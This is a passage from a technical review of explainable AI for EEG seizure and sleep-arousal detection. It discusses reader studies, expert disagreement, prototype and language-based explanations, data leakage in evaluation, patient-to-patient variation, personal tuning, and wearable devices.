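For the reader study, Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people, none of them experts in EEG or machine learning. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors in fields such as neurology and dermatology. After going through basic training material, participants classified 100 samples twice, once with the model's help and once without. The two sessions were two weeks apart and used different sample orders, and nobody received feedback. Eight people finished both stages, and two dropped out after the first.

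| Reader | Stage with help | Correct without help | Correct with help | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Second | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Second | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 5 | Second | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 8 | Second | 52% | 79% | 27 |
| 4 | First | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 6 | First | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | First | 56% | 67% | 11 |
| Average | | 47% | 71% | 24 |

Every reader did better with help, whichever stage came first, so practice can't account for the whole gain. Practice may have added to it, since readers who had help second gained 27 points on average and those who had it first gained 20. With help, readers also agreed with each other more often, in 62% of comparisons instead of 47%.

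Readers took an average of 32 seconds per sample with the help and 25 seconds without it, a difference that would add about 12 minutes to a review of 100 marks.

The 100 samples were easier to read than typical EEG from a ward, because the researchers chose ones on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class. On a ward, seizures are rare and doubtful patterns are common, so a model is likely to make more mistakes. The study therefore provides little evidence about what readers do when the model is wrong, which is when someone reviewing false alarms most needs help.

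A larger problem is that no group used the AI without the explanation. The screen in the aided stage showed the EEG, one matching prototype and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities. A reader who ignored the prototype and picked the tallest bar might have improved just as much. The researchers compared readers with and without help, but not with the model alone on the same 100 samples, so it is also unclear whether the readers improved on its answers.

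In comments that Barnett and colleagues collected afterwards, one reader found it "useful to have the probabilities", another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs, and a third wanted more varied prototypes. All seven people who answered the survey would recommend the system to those learning to identify these patterns. The experiment is good evidence that this model helps non-specialists with clear cases, but it is not good evidence that the explanations help them.

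### How certain the correct answer is

"Correct" in this study means the answer that most experts gave. In the full collection, 124 raters from 18 centres labelled the middle ten seconds of each sample. Two raters chose the same class only 52% of the time on average. Researchers usually adjust such a figure for agreement by luck, with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

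If raters used the six classes equally often, they would agree by chance about 17% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement would be (0.52 − 0.17) / 0.83 = 0.42. Barnett and colleagues report the same value and call it moderate.

An average expert rater agreed with the majority on 65% of the samples. The aided readers reached 71%, but this doesn't show that they outperformed the experts, because the readers saw only samples with strong agreement among the raters.

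The winning label can also have less than majority support. If 20 experts split 8 for seizure, 7 for LPD and 5 for other, the sample is labeled a seizure even though 12 of them chose something else. A detector that marks it is then scored as correct, and one that doesn't is scored as having missed a seizure.

Experts disagree at least as often about spikes between seizures. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists judged whether each of 16,499 one-second samples contained a spike or similar discharge, and they were not unanimous on about 81% of them.

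Prototype displays can show when experts disagree. The full version of ProtoPMed-EEG shows how the experts voted on each stored example. A nurse who saw that the experts were split on the closest match would have a good reason to call a neurologist, even if the model's probability was high.

### Professional scorers with and without explanations

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight professional sleep scorers, a group missing from the prototype study. Each had at least four years of experience. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the EEG. A deep-learning detector suggested where each arousal began. Its developers had tuned it to miss few arousals, accepting more false marks in exchange.

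Each person worked under four conditions. They saw the detector's marks either from the start or, as a quality check, only after marking the recording unaided, and the marks came either with or without explanations. The explanations consisted of a trace of the detector's confidence, its threshold, the most likely moment of onset, a chart of the most influential channels overall, and a map of the ten most influential channels for each mark. The maps used DeepLIFT, the method that had done best on simulated EEG.

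Kraft and colleagues scored the results against two standards, because the answer depends on whose labels count as correct. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true events found with the share of marks that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| Standard | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the hospital whose data trained the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
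| Consensus of the participants and the hospital's label | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI's help produced a statistically significant improvement when scorers were judged against the hospital's labels, but made no difference when they were judged against the consensus. Scorers found more of the true events with help (84% instead of 69%), but on average they made 11 more correct marks and 29 more wrong ones. The hospital's labels favour an AI that learned from them, while the consensus favours unaided scorers because the researchers built it largely from the scorers' own unaided marks. The experiment does establish that the detector led people to mark EEGs more like the experts who had trained it.

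#### Did the explanations add anything?

Kraft and colleagues report that explained marks beat bare ones by about 30% when scorers used them as a quality check. That figure compares ratios, in which they divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. All the scores in this table use the hospital's labels:

| Condition | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
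| Quality check, explained | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |
| Quality check, bare marks | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| From the start, explained | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| From the start, bare marks | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |

Each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did worse on both recordings that came with explanations, so dividing by its score raised the ratio for those conditions. Without that division, F1 was only about 13% higher for the quality check with explanations than for the one without (0.59 against 0.52), and it was slightly lower when explanations were shown from the start (0.54 against 0.58). Even these differences may come from the recordings rather than the explanations.

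The quality checks allow a fairer comparison, because the scorers had first marked the same recordings unaided. The accuracy of their total count rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when the marks came with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 when they did not. With eight scorers, neither gain was distinguishable from chance. Explanations may have helped a little, but they roughly doubled the time taken.

Explanations had a clearer effect on trust. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without them, and their trust in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Seven of the eight said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes. But the scorer who said that the AI had marked 95% correctly had the lowest F1 against the consensus, both alone and with the AI's help. In one session without explanations, this person looked only at what the AI had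 flagged and finished in five minutes.

The overall chart also gave reason for caution, because it showed that the detector relied most on abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing, whereas the official scoring rules require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. One participant noticed that the AI used very different data from a human scorer, and another wanted it to prioritize changes in EEG frequency. Even so, participants rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility. The chart was valuable to the detector's developers, but it did not make the scorers more cautious as a group.

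#### What carries over to seizures

Seizure detectors probably also pull readers towards their training labels, since experts disagree about seizures and seizure-like patterns too. If a hospital buys a detector trained elsewhere, its readers may become more consistent without becoming more correct. Readers' willingness to accept wrong marks is a greater worry with seizure detectors than with sleep software, because most of a seizure detector's marks can be false. In Epitel's test of its four-channel module, about 85% of the marks were false.

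Extra time per mark would matter less in reviewing home EEG than in sleep scoring. A sleep scorer handles well over a hundred marks in a few hours of recording, while a technician reviewing home EEG might see four a day and could spend a minute on each. In Kraft and colleagues' experiment, scorers' counts were most accurate when they used the AI only after an unaided reading, but that order is impractical for days of recording and impossible for a live alarm. The scorers also had no emergency to attend to.

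In trials from other specialties, the effect of explanations varied with the reader and the type of explanation. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly. In another study, by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists reading chest X-rays did better when the AI highlighted features of the image than when it showed prototypes. Barnett and colleagues tested prototypes on non-specialists, so their result may not hold for neurologists.

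### Whether experts accept the matches

A prototype can help a reader only if the reader can also see the similarity that the network computes between it and the new recording. Tang and colleagues tested this with ProtoEEG-kNN, their model for detecting spikes. It compares each new sample with all 12,411 samples in its training set, rather than with a small set of prototypes, and averages the expert labels of the ten closest. Its similarity measure combines the network's features with the range, variance and frequency content of each channel, and gives more weight to channels that look spike-like by themselves.

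Four neurologists and an EEG trainee each saw 100 clear examples of spikes. For each example, they ranked four candidate matches without knowing where the matches came from.

| Source of the match | Share of first places |
|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47% |
| Deep kNN, a simpler method that also searches for neighbours | 37% |
| A random sample with the same expert label | 10% |
| An ordinary prototype network | 5% |

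Experts ranked the ordinary prototype network's matches below examples chosen at random from the right class. Its explanations had high fidelity by design, and its accuracy was 80%, almost the same as ProtoEEG-kNN's 81% and above the 77% of SpikeNet, the opaque model on which Tang and colleagues built theirs. So a model can be accurate and have faithful explanations, yet show experts examples they consider poor. The matches were probably poor because a few prototypes can't cover the variety of real spikes. Seizures also vary a great deal, and ProtoPMed-EEG has only five prototypes specific to them, but nobody has ranked its matches in this way.

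Tang and colleagues measured which matches experts preferred. They did not ask anyone to decide whether a doubtful sample contained a spike, with or without the matches.

*XAI4EEG* (Raab, Theissler and Spiliopoulou, 2023) tested explanations of a seizure detector's predictions on users working under time pressure. Its displays arrange SHAP scores by frequency band, electrode position and time. Users checked the predictions much faster with these displays than with standard SHAP plots, and felt more confident. This is useful evidence about layout, but it does not show that users make better decisions with either display than with none. Kraft and colleagues' overconfident scorer illustrates why confidence is a poor measure of accuracy.

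### Explanations in words

Some recent systems explain their outputs in sentences, which suits clinicians who think in terms such as "spike-and-wave". Whether the sentences describe how the detector reached its output depends on how the developers produce them.

In *LLM-Powered Cross-Modal Alignment for Explainable Seizure Detection from EEG*, Riazi, Shama and Venkataraman add a small network to a trained seizure detector. The network uses the detector's internal numbers to predict which of 20 concepts, such as "sharp wave" or "slowing", are present, and a language model turns the list into a summary. They tested the network on 642 recordings from 120 patients. On average, about a third of the concepts it named were in the reference list (a precision of 0.32), and it found about half of the concepts on that list. A language model had extracted the reference list from one expert's notes.

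Even a perfect list of concepts would not explain the alarm, because the detector computes its score without using them. The extra network learns to match clinical notes, not to identify what triggered the detector. If the summary mentioned spike-and-wave activity when the detector had responded to muscle activity, nothing in the system would reveal the mismatch. A concept-bottleneck model avoids this problem by calculating the decision from the concepts, but it requires developers to change the detector itself.

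Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG*, tie the text more closely to the decision. Their program finds the stored recordings most similar to the new one and decides by a vote of their labels whether the new one contains a spike or similar discharge. It then instructs a language model to copy, word for word, the report attached to the most relevant of those recordings. This leaves the model little room to invent anything, and the reader can look up the case. But the copied report describes a different stretch of EEG and may give the wrong location for this one.

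The researchers scored the reports by their word overlap with the correct text. On recordings from 11 children in Wuhan, the score was 90%, against 74% for a random report of the same class. The same children appear in the training and test data, so the program may often have copied a report about the same child. On a public collection, the score was 64%, against 62% for a random report of the same class. A program had produced the correct texts in that collection by filling in templates. Zhu and colleagues rightly warn that EEG reports are so formulaic that an unrelated one can score well.

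Neither group tested whether its text helps a reader. Such a test would need to include cases in which the sentence is wrong.

### The dispute about reasons and performance

These experiments bear on a disagreement about what medicine should require of AI. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of both prototype models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. In her view, users also can't tell which explanations are wrong. Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, and concludes that developers should use them wherever the stakes are high.

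EEG research supports much of Rudin's view. Attribution methods that do well on one network fail on another, and both prototype models were about as accurate as the opaque networks they started from, or better. But fidelity did not make the explanations useful, and the experts in Tang and colleagues' study ranked the ordinary prototype network's matches last. The same team then improved the matches without losing accuracy, so poor matches are a fair reason to improve prototype models rather than abandon them. However, a reader still can't see why the first layers of either model represent two recordings as similar.

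Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they rely on many treatments because trials have shown them to work. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London therefore thinks verifying that a system is accurate for a particular use matters more than being able to explain its results. By this argument, Ceribell's test on 1,701 patients is more useful to a nurse than any explanatory map.

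The objection to London's position is that a test result describes a population, whereas a nurse has to judge a single alarm. Ceribell's overall figures imply that about one alarm in five is real for a patient with one episode a day, but they don't identify which alarms are real. Performance also changes between hospitals, as it did for SeizureTransformer in Denmark. London's position can account for these changes because it calls for testing in the setting where people will use the system. For judging a single alarm, however, it can offer only the EEG trace, which a neurologist can read and most nurses cannot.

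In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a single decision. A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a model's output, but not whether the model used them sensibly, and people tend to assume it used them as they would have. The three recommend thorough testing instead, though they consider explanations useful for checking models during development.

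Kraft and colleagues' results fit this argument closely, since explanations raised trust far more clearly than they raised accuracy. Gabeff and colleagues' finding that their detector had mainly learned to respond to large signals also fits, because developers can act on that kind of fault. The argument is weaker against prototypes. A labelled recording of a real seizure may help an inexperienced reader as an atlas does, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. One reader in Barnett and colleagues' study called the system "a useful reference when in trouble".

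### The comparison that would decide it

An experiment could separate these positions by giving the same readers marks from one seizure detector in four forms:

- no marks at all
- marks with a confidence level that the developers have checked against real outcomes
- the same marks and confidence level, plus the stored example that the model found most similar
- the same marks and confidence level, plus a random example of the same class

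Every recording would have to appear in every form, with different readers seeing each form, so that a difficult patient could not distort the result, as happened in the sleep study. The recordings should be consecutive ones from a ward or home monitoring, not selected for clear cases. A panel separate from the readers should set the correct answers using the full set of electrodes and video, and record where its members disagree.

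Experiments should mainly measure how often readers reject false marks and keep real ones, how long they take, and how many seizures they find that the detector missed. The number of detector errors matters as much as the number of readers. If a model is right on 90 of 100 samples, eight readers make only 80 decisions about its mistakes, all on the same ten samples. Data like Epitel's, with 415 false marks and 75 detected seizures, would include plenty of false marks but far fewer missed seizures.

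If readers did no better with the model's own example than with the confidence level alone, a hospital would have little reason to pay for explanations, as London and Ghassemi and colleagues would expect. If the model's own example and a random one helped equally, the benefit would come from having an atlas, which an opaque detector could also supply. Rudin's argument would gain the most support if the model's own example helped more than the random one, especially on false alarms. The researchers could also test attribution maps by adding a fifth form with a map in place of the example and a sixth with a map from a different recording.

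## Studies of how detectors and their explanations vary between patients

Experiments with readers usually average results across many patients, so a display that helps on average could still mislead readers about particular patients. Averages can also hide a detector's failures on some patients, and researchers have studied this variation far more thoroughly for accuracy than for explanations.

### What differs from one patient to the next

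How a seizure looks on EEG depends on the kind of epilepsy and where in the brain the seizure begins. A rhythm that starts near the surface over one temple is easy to see at the scalp, while one that starts deep in the brain may barely show. Public collections cover this variety unevenly. For example, *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (de Rooij and Hunyadi, 2025) reports that 91% of the seizures in SeizeIT1, a Belgian collection from patients under evaluation for surgery, began in or near the temporal lobe. A good result on SeizeIT1 is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find seizures that begin at the back of the head. The seizures also lasted from 11 to 695 seconds, and length affects detection. In the 2025 challenge, the seizures that fewer than a quarter of the programs found had a median length of 48 seconds, against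 118 seconds for those that more than three-quarters found.

Seizures and the EEG between them both change with age. In *Application of deconvolutional networks for feature interpretability in epilepsy detection*, Shao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a network on each of 23 cases from the Boston children's collection after training it on the other cases. Five of the children were three and a half or younger. The network detected only 54% to 65% of the two-second seizure windows in four of them, but 96% in the fifth. Young age is therefore a reason for caution, though it does not predict the result.

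The background rhythm between seizures varies too. Some patients have constant slow activity from an old injury, the kind of pattern that caused false alarms in Saab and colleagues' network. Benzodiazepines add fast activity to the background, and some antiseizure drugs slow the resting rhythm. Doctors on a monitoring unit often reduce a patient's medication to bring on seizures, so the EEG a detector is trained on there may differ from the patient's EEG at home on the full dose.

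*Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists seizure shape, sensor placement and environmental noise as varying both between patients and within the same patient. Some systems also need information about the patient before use. De Rooij and Hunyadi's behind-the-ear detector takes one of its two channels from the side of the head where the patient's seizures arise, so that side has to be identified first.

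### Three ways to test a detector

Developers can test a detector within one patient, training it on some of the patient's recordings and testing it on others. This estimates how well a detector trained on a patient will recognise that patient's next seizure. They can instead train on all patients but one, test on the patient left out, and repeat until each patient has been left out once. This estimates performance on a new patient at the same hospital, with the same equipment and the same experts marking seizures. The hardest test uses data from another hospital, where the patients, equipment and experts are all different. A buyer of a patient-independent detector needs results from this last test, but papers often report within-patient results.

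#### Why random splits of windows inflate results

If a developer cuts a 60-second seizure into 30 two-second windows and sends a random fifth of all windows to the test set, about 24 windows of that seizure stay in the training set. Nearly every test window then has a neighbour in the training set. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that EEG segments recorded close together share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the same background brain state. The network can therefore score well by recognising this seizure, without learning what seizures in general look like.

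Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, evaluated a published seizure-detection network twice using data on 14 patients from Siena, once with random segments held back and once with whole patients held back. The random split strongly overestimated performance on new patients. They also surveyed 63 studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify disease, and most had used a random split.

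In *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning*, Ranasingha, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2025) trained a network on EEG and heart recordings from nine newborns. It classified about 97.5% of windows correctly when they split the windows at random, but about 58.5% when they tested it on a baby left out of training. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 58% in the second test, where guessing would average 50%. The network predicted seizures, which is harder than detecting them, so the gap may be smaller for a detector. Such gaps are probably not limited to seizure research. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, conventional classifiers lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers split the data by child instead of by segment.

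Test data can still leak into development when whole patients are held back. Developers who choose the best channels using the whole dataset before dividing it have already used the test patients. A similar problem arises when they use the same patients to choose among many versions of a network and to calculate the reported score. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared over 100,000 trained models and found that this practice favours large networks that overfit the patients used to choose them. The remedy is to make such choices within the training data and keep a separate group of patients for the final score.

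Two of the Boston cases are recordings of the same girl, made a year and a half apart. Shao and colleagues left out one case at a time for testing, so when they tested on either of hers, the training data included the other. This affects only two of the 23 results, but neither measures performance on a new patient.

#### Scores on other hospitals' patients

SzCORE has made results from different groups easier to compare, because it fixes what counts as a match. Its headline measure is the F1 score:

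F1 = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision)

Researchers still have to decide how to combine results across patients. *RobustSeiz* (2026), which tests how well detectors withstand noise, adds up the counts over a whole collection before calculating the score, whereas the challenge scored each patient and averaged the scores. A detector that finds all 90 of one patient's seizures and none of another's 10 has a pooled sensitivity of 90% but an average per patient of 50%. The average per patient is closer to what a doctor with a new patient wants to know.

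The challenge results changed between versions for a related reason. The winning team's paper, *Large EEG-U-Transformer for Time-Step Level Detection Without Pre-Training* (2025), lists an F1 of 0.43 and a precision of 0.45 for SeizureTransformer. The organisers' paper, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, gives 0.32 and 0.29. It counts precision as zero for any patient in whom a program marks no seizures, which probably explains most of the difference. The score of a program that made 24 false alarms a day, and so rarely marked nothing, fell only from 0.20 to 0.19.

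The average of 0.32 is low, and scores varied widely between patients. In 15 of the 65 patients, all five leading programs scored zero, which the organisers attribute to seizure patterns peculiar to those patients. SeizureTransformer had the highest average score, but HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank across patients, despite an F1 of only 0.24. A detector that marks little as seizure tends to do very well in some patients and fail completely in others.

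The programs' false detections also differed. For 91% of them, fewer than a quarter of the programs made the same mistake. A generic list of causes of false detections would therefore be of limited use to ward staff, who need a list for the product they have.

Some of the gap between hospitals comes from how often patients have seizures. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, 2026) lists 469 seizures in about 127 hours for the Temple University test set, or nearly four an hour, and about one a day for SeizeIT1. If a detector found 70% of seizures and raised one false alarm every two hours on both datasets, about 84% of its alarms would be real on the Temple set and 6% on SeizeIT1. Its precision, and therefore its F1, would be much lower on SeizeIT1 even though the detector was equally good on both.

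Sverrisson and Guðmundsson tried to narrow the gap with more varied training data. They added home recordings to the Temple collection, keeping only the hours that contained a seizure out of 589 days. Their network also uses the 32 seconds before and after the 16 seconds it classifies, as a human reader would. It had a higher F1 than SeizureTransformer on the Temple and Siena test sets. On SeizeIT1 it found many more seizures than SeizureTransformer but had a lower F1 when they counted whole events.

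### What personal tuning gains

The alternative is to adapt the detector to each patient. De Rooij and Hunyadi compared three versions of a behind-the-ear detector in 15 people who had at least five seizures each. It was a kernel machine, a simpler kind of model than a deep network, working on 21 measured features per channel. The first version learned only from other patients, the second only from one of the patient's own seizures, and the third started from the first and adjusted itself to that one seizure. The adjustment minimised

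error on the patient's data + μ × (distance from the general model's weights)²

A large μ keeps the result close to the general model, and a small one lets the patient's data dominate. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions found about 63% of seizures, which allows their false alarms to be compared.

| Version | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients only | 0.49 | 12.0 |
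| One of the patient's own seizures only | 0.35 | 26.2 |
| General model adjusted to that seizure | 0.52 | 5.2 |

Adjustment more than halved false alarms on average. It gave the best result for nine of the 15 patients but performed worse than the general model for five. The general model already tended to work well for those five, with F1 scores above 0.6. Picking the best μ for each patient raised the average F1 to 0.58, but this is an upper limit because the researchers used the test results to pick it, and nobody on a ward would know the right value in advance.

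Deep networks can gain more from personalization. *Personalization on a Budget* (Shahbazinia, Dan and colleagues, 2025) describes EpiSMART, which keeps retraining a small network as a patient's recording arrives. An expert labels the first hour, which includes a seizure because the researchers rearranged the recordings to begin with one. After that, the expert labels only windows where the network's prediction is uncertain or is a seizure, about six and a half minutes a day. In the 24 Boston cases, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.70, and false alarms fell from 7.1 to 1.7 a day.

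The choice of windows mattered a great deal. When the researchers retrained the network on randomly chosen windows, with the same amount of labelling, F1 stayed at 0.49 and false alarms rose to almost 21 a day. Tuning can therefore make a patient's detector much worse than the one the hospital bought.

Tuning on more of a patient's data does not always improve results. *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* (2025) uses recordings from electrodes inside the skull. In the longer recordings, tuning on one seizure worked better than tuning on more, while in a smaller collection of short recordings one seizure was too few.

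Ranasingha and colleagues report the largest gain. Tuning on five minutes of a baby's own EEG from before a seizure and five from a calm period raised accuracy from 58.5% to 95.9%. Some of this gain may come from the same leak on a smaller scale, because three of the nine babies had only one recorded seizure, so their tuning and test windows came from the same half-hour before it.

### How explanations differ between patients

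An attribution map depends on both the network and the recording, so a fixed model can give different explanations for two patients. If each patient has a separate model, the maps can differ because of the recordings, the models or both, and a reader cannot tell which.

Mansour, Khnaisser and Partamian (2020), in *An Explainable Model for EEG Seizure Detection based on Connectivity Features*, calculated how much each input contributed to a single model's decisions. The inputs were seven measures of how strongly pairs of channels vary together. Averaged over all the data, two of the seven mattered more during seizures than outside them. The plots differed from patient to patient and changed somewhat within the same patient. Mansour and colleagues took this as confirmation that seizure patterns vary between people.

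That is plausible, but their study cannot establish it. They split the data 85/15 without separating patients, so the network may have learned to recognise individuals, and the plots may partly show how it did so. They also did not test how faithfully their contribution scores reflected the network's behaviour, and an unreliable method would produce varied plots even if the network treated all patients alike.

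Ranasingha and colleagues compared a SHAP map of each of their nine babies' scalps with the seizure location in the medical record. In most babies, the highlighted channels partly matched that location. They trained the network used for the maps on other windows from the same babies. It was not the network they tested on unseen babies, and they had not tuned it. Each map also averages only three windows from before a seizure. The maps therefore don't show what the general detector would do with a new baby, or what tuning changes.

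Outside epilepsy, *Subject-Specific Analysis of Self-Initiated Attention Shifts from EEG* (2026) examined separate models for each participant. Fast gamma activity had the largest influence on average, but its share varied widely and it did not dominate in everyone. Muscles also produce fast activity at the scalp, so some of this variation may come from how much participants tensed their faces.

In all of these studies, explanations vary between people. None of the studies separates variation caused by the patient's brain from variation caused by the network or the explanation method. A developer could separate them by running a removal test on each patient's maps and comparing only the maps that pass.

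### Why an average can be wrong for every patient

Researchers often summarise a detector by averaging its explanation maps over all patients. *Canine EEG Helps Human* (2024), for example, defines a channel's importance as its mean SHAP value over all samples. *PySeizure* (2025) shows channel importance separately for each pair of training and test datasets. A developer could use these plots to check whether a network relies on different channels at a different hospital, but each plot still combines data from multiple patients.

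Averaging explanations across patients can hide what the detector relies on in each one. If five patients have seizures in the left temporal lobe and five in the right, and the detector gives 90% of the credit to the affected side in each patient, the average is 50% for each side. A neurologist would conclude from this average that the detector weighs both sides equally, which is not true for any of the ten patients. Averaging frequencies causes the same problem. If half the patients have a 5 Hz seizure rhythm and half have a 9 Hz rhythm, the average is 7 Hz, which matches no patient.

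Averaging signed scores can cause the opposite error, making an important channel look irrelevant. If a channel raises the score by 2 points in five patients and lowers it by 2 in the other five, its average effect is zero, although it mattered in every case. Averaging absolute values avoids this but doesn't solve the problem with the left and right temples.

Averaging maps over seizures also gives more weight to patients with more seizures. In Shao and colleagues' data, one child contributed 27 seizures and several others contributed three each, so that child's maps would count nine times as much as those of each of the others.

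Shao and colleagues conclude that six electrode positions, including FZ, CZ and T8, influence seizures more than the others do, but their evidence is a plot of channel weights for 20 seconds around a single patient's first seizure. They acknowledge that the useful channels differ between subjects, which undercuts this general conclusion.

Explanations averaged across patients can show developers whether a detector generally relies on muscle frequencies. For clinicians, a count would be more informative, such as "the left temporal channels received the most credit in 5 of 10 patients".

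### One model for everyone, or one for each patient

A manufacturer can test a fixed detector once and publish the results, including false alarms by age, their usual causes, and whether its attribution maps pass a removal test. All users can then rely on the same document. But average results would not warn the doctors of patients like the 15 in the Danish recordings, for whom the leading detectors were useless.

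Tuning may help some of those patients, but it also replaces the model that the manufacturer documented. A fidelity test on the general detector therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for the tuned one. EpiSMART retrains itself about six times a day, so each version is used for under four hours. The update plans in the clearance files rely on testing each version and notifying customers. That could work for a yearly release, but nobody could do it by hand for every patient several times a day.

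There is also too little data to check a personal model properly. If a developer holds back two seizures and the tuned detector finds both, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to about 16%. The dispute over muscle activity in patient 8902, whose model was also tested on only two seizures, showed that explanations are no easier to check with so few events.

An automatic check after each update could close part of the gap. The software could run the new version on a stored set of the patient's recordings, repeat the removal test on its maps, and return to the previous version if either result got worse. The tuning studies by De Rooij and Hunyadi and by Shahbazinia and colleagues measured detection performance and computing requirements, but did not examine whether explanations remained reliable after tuning.

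### Five responses

Developers could deal with differences between patients in at least five ways that stop short of retraining the whole network.

| Response | What it needs from the patient | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with an explanation for each alarm | Nothing | Tried, but without fidelity tests for each patient |
| A reference input from the patient's own background | A stretch of ordinary EEG | Proposal for seizures; tried on a depression detector |
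| Prototypes from the patient's own past seizures | At least one recorded seizure | Proposal; EpiSMART stores such seizures, but only for training |
| Adjusting only the threshold | Some marked seizures or false alarms, or recent background EEG | Tested for detection, not for its effect on readers |
| Reporting results for each patient in the tests | Nothing | Already done by some developers |

Explaining each alarm of a single model is the simplest option and avoids the errors of averaging, but it can't help patients whose seizures the detector misses.

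A personal reference input would explain each alarm as a change from the patient's usual EEG. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* calculated integrated gradients with a reference from each person and with a flat signal, to see how much the choice affected the maps. For seizures, someone would have to decide what counts as usual. A waking reference would make ordinary sleep look abnormal, and one recorded before a change of drugs would soon be out of date. The worst case would be a reference recorded during a prolonged, unrecognised seizure, because the map would then subtract the evidence for that seizure.

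Prototypes from the patient's own recordings would suit people whose seizures all look alike. A nurse could easily compare a new alarm with an earlier confirmed seizure shown beside it, and the software could store the patient's confirmed false alarms in the same way. Tang and colleagues found that a few prototypes could not cover the variety of spikes across many people, but a single patient's seizures may vary less. The display would not help with a first seizure, and it might lead staff to dismiss a new type of seizure because it matched no stored example.

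Adjusting the threshold leaves the network alone. The map of a raw score does not depend on the threshold, so any fidelity test remains valid, although the published false alarm rate does not. The challenge included three versions of one program, S4Seizure, that differed in their threshold:

| Version | Seizures found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | 30% | 2 |
| v1 | 49% | 7 |
| v3 | 56% | 13 |

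The developers used the same thresholds for every patient. Thresholds could instead be set for each patient, and the challenge organisers list tuning by clinicians as a subject for future research. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson used a single threshold of 0.85 but cite an older method that adjusts the threshold automatically from the previous ten minutes of seizure-free EEG. No threshold can make a detector useful for a patient if it scores that patient's seizures no higher than the rest of the recording. For the youngest child in Shao and colleagues' study, aged one and a half, the area under the ROC curve was 0.51, where 0.50 is chance.

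Manufacturers have already calculated results for each patient, so publishing them would take almost no extra work. A range alone, such as Epitel's zero to 22 false alarms a day, shows doctors that performance varies but doesn't help them predict where the next patient will fall. The results are more useful when reported with each patient's age, seizure type, background EEG and electrode set. Shao and colleagues published each patient's age and results, which lets readers see that the network is weak in very young children.

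In de Rooij and Hunyadi's study, most of the patients whom tuning harmed had already done well with the general model. A hospital could therefore run the general detector first, have a technician check its marks for a few days, and tune it only for patients for whom it works badly. The other patients would keep the version the manufacturer tested.

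## Studies of explanation on wearable devices

Most studies so far have used hospital recordings made with many electrodes. Wearables have few EEG channels or none, and the two main kinds are wearable EEG devices and wristbands. A clinician can later read the trace from a wearable EEG device, but nobody can check a wristband's alarms this way because it records no EEG.

### What changes outside hospital

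Climbing stairs or sitting in a hot room can change a wrist device's signals much as a seizure does.

Daily life also adds noise, and the amount varies with the wearer and the time of day. The American Epilepsy Society's *Position Statement on Noninvasive Seizure Detection/Alerting Devices* (2026), written jointly with two patient organisations, lists sleep stage, resting heart rate and physical activity among the factors that affect false alarms. Deep sleep suppresses the skin's sweat response, and the loss of muscle tone in REM sleep alters the movement signal. An explanation that gives skin conductance no role in an alarm would therefore be less informative during deep sleep than when the wearer is awake.

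Wearable devices are small, and any explanations they compute draw on the same battery as the rest of the device. The Sensor Dot, which Swinnen, Bhagubai and colleagues (2026) tested in *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device*, weighs 6.3 grams and runs for about 24 hours on a charge. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* describes a device whose microcontroller runs a set of decision trees, which need far less memory and power than a large neural network.

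### Wearable EEG and the clinician who reads it later

Swinnen and colleagues recruited 192 adults with focal epilepsy who were in hospital for video-EEG. The patients also wore the Sensor Dot, which recorded the heart's electrical activity (ECG) and two EEG channels from behind the ears. The hospital's recordings showed 616 seizures.

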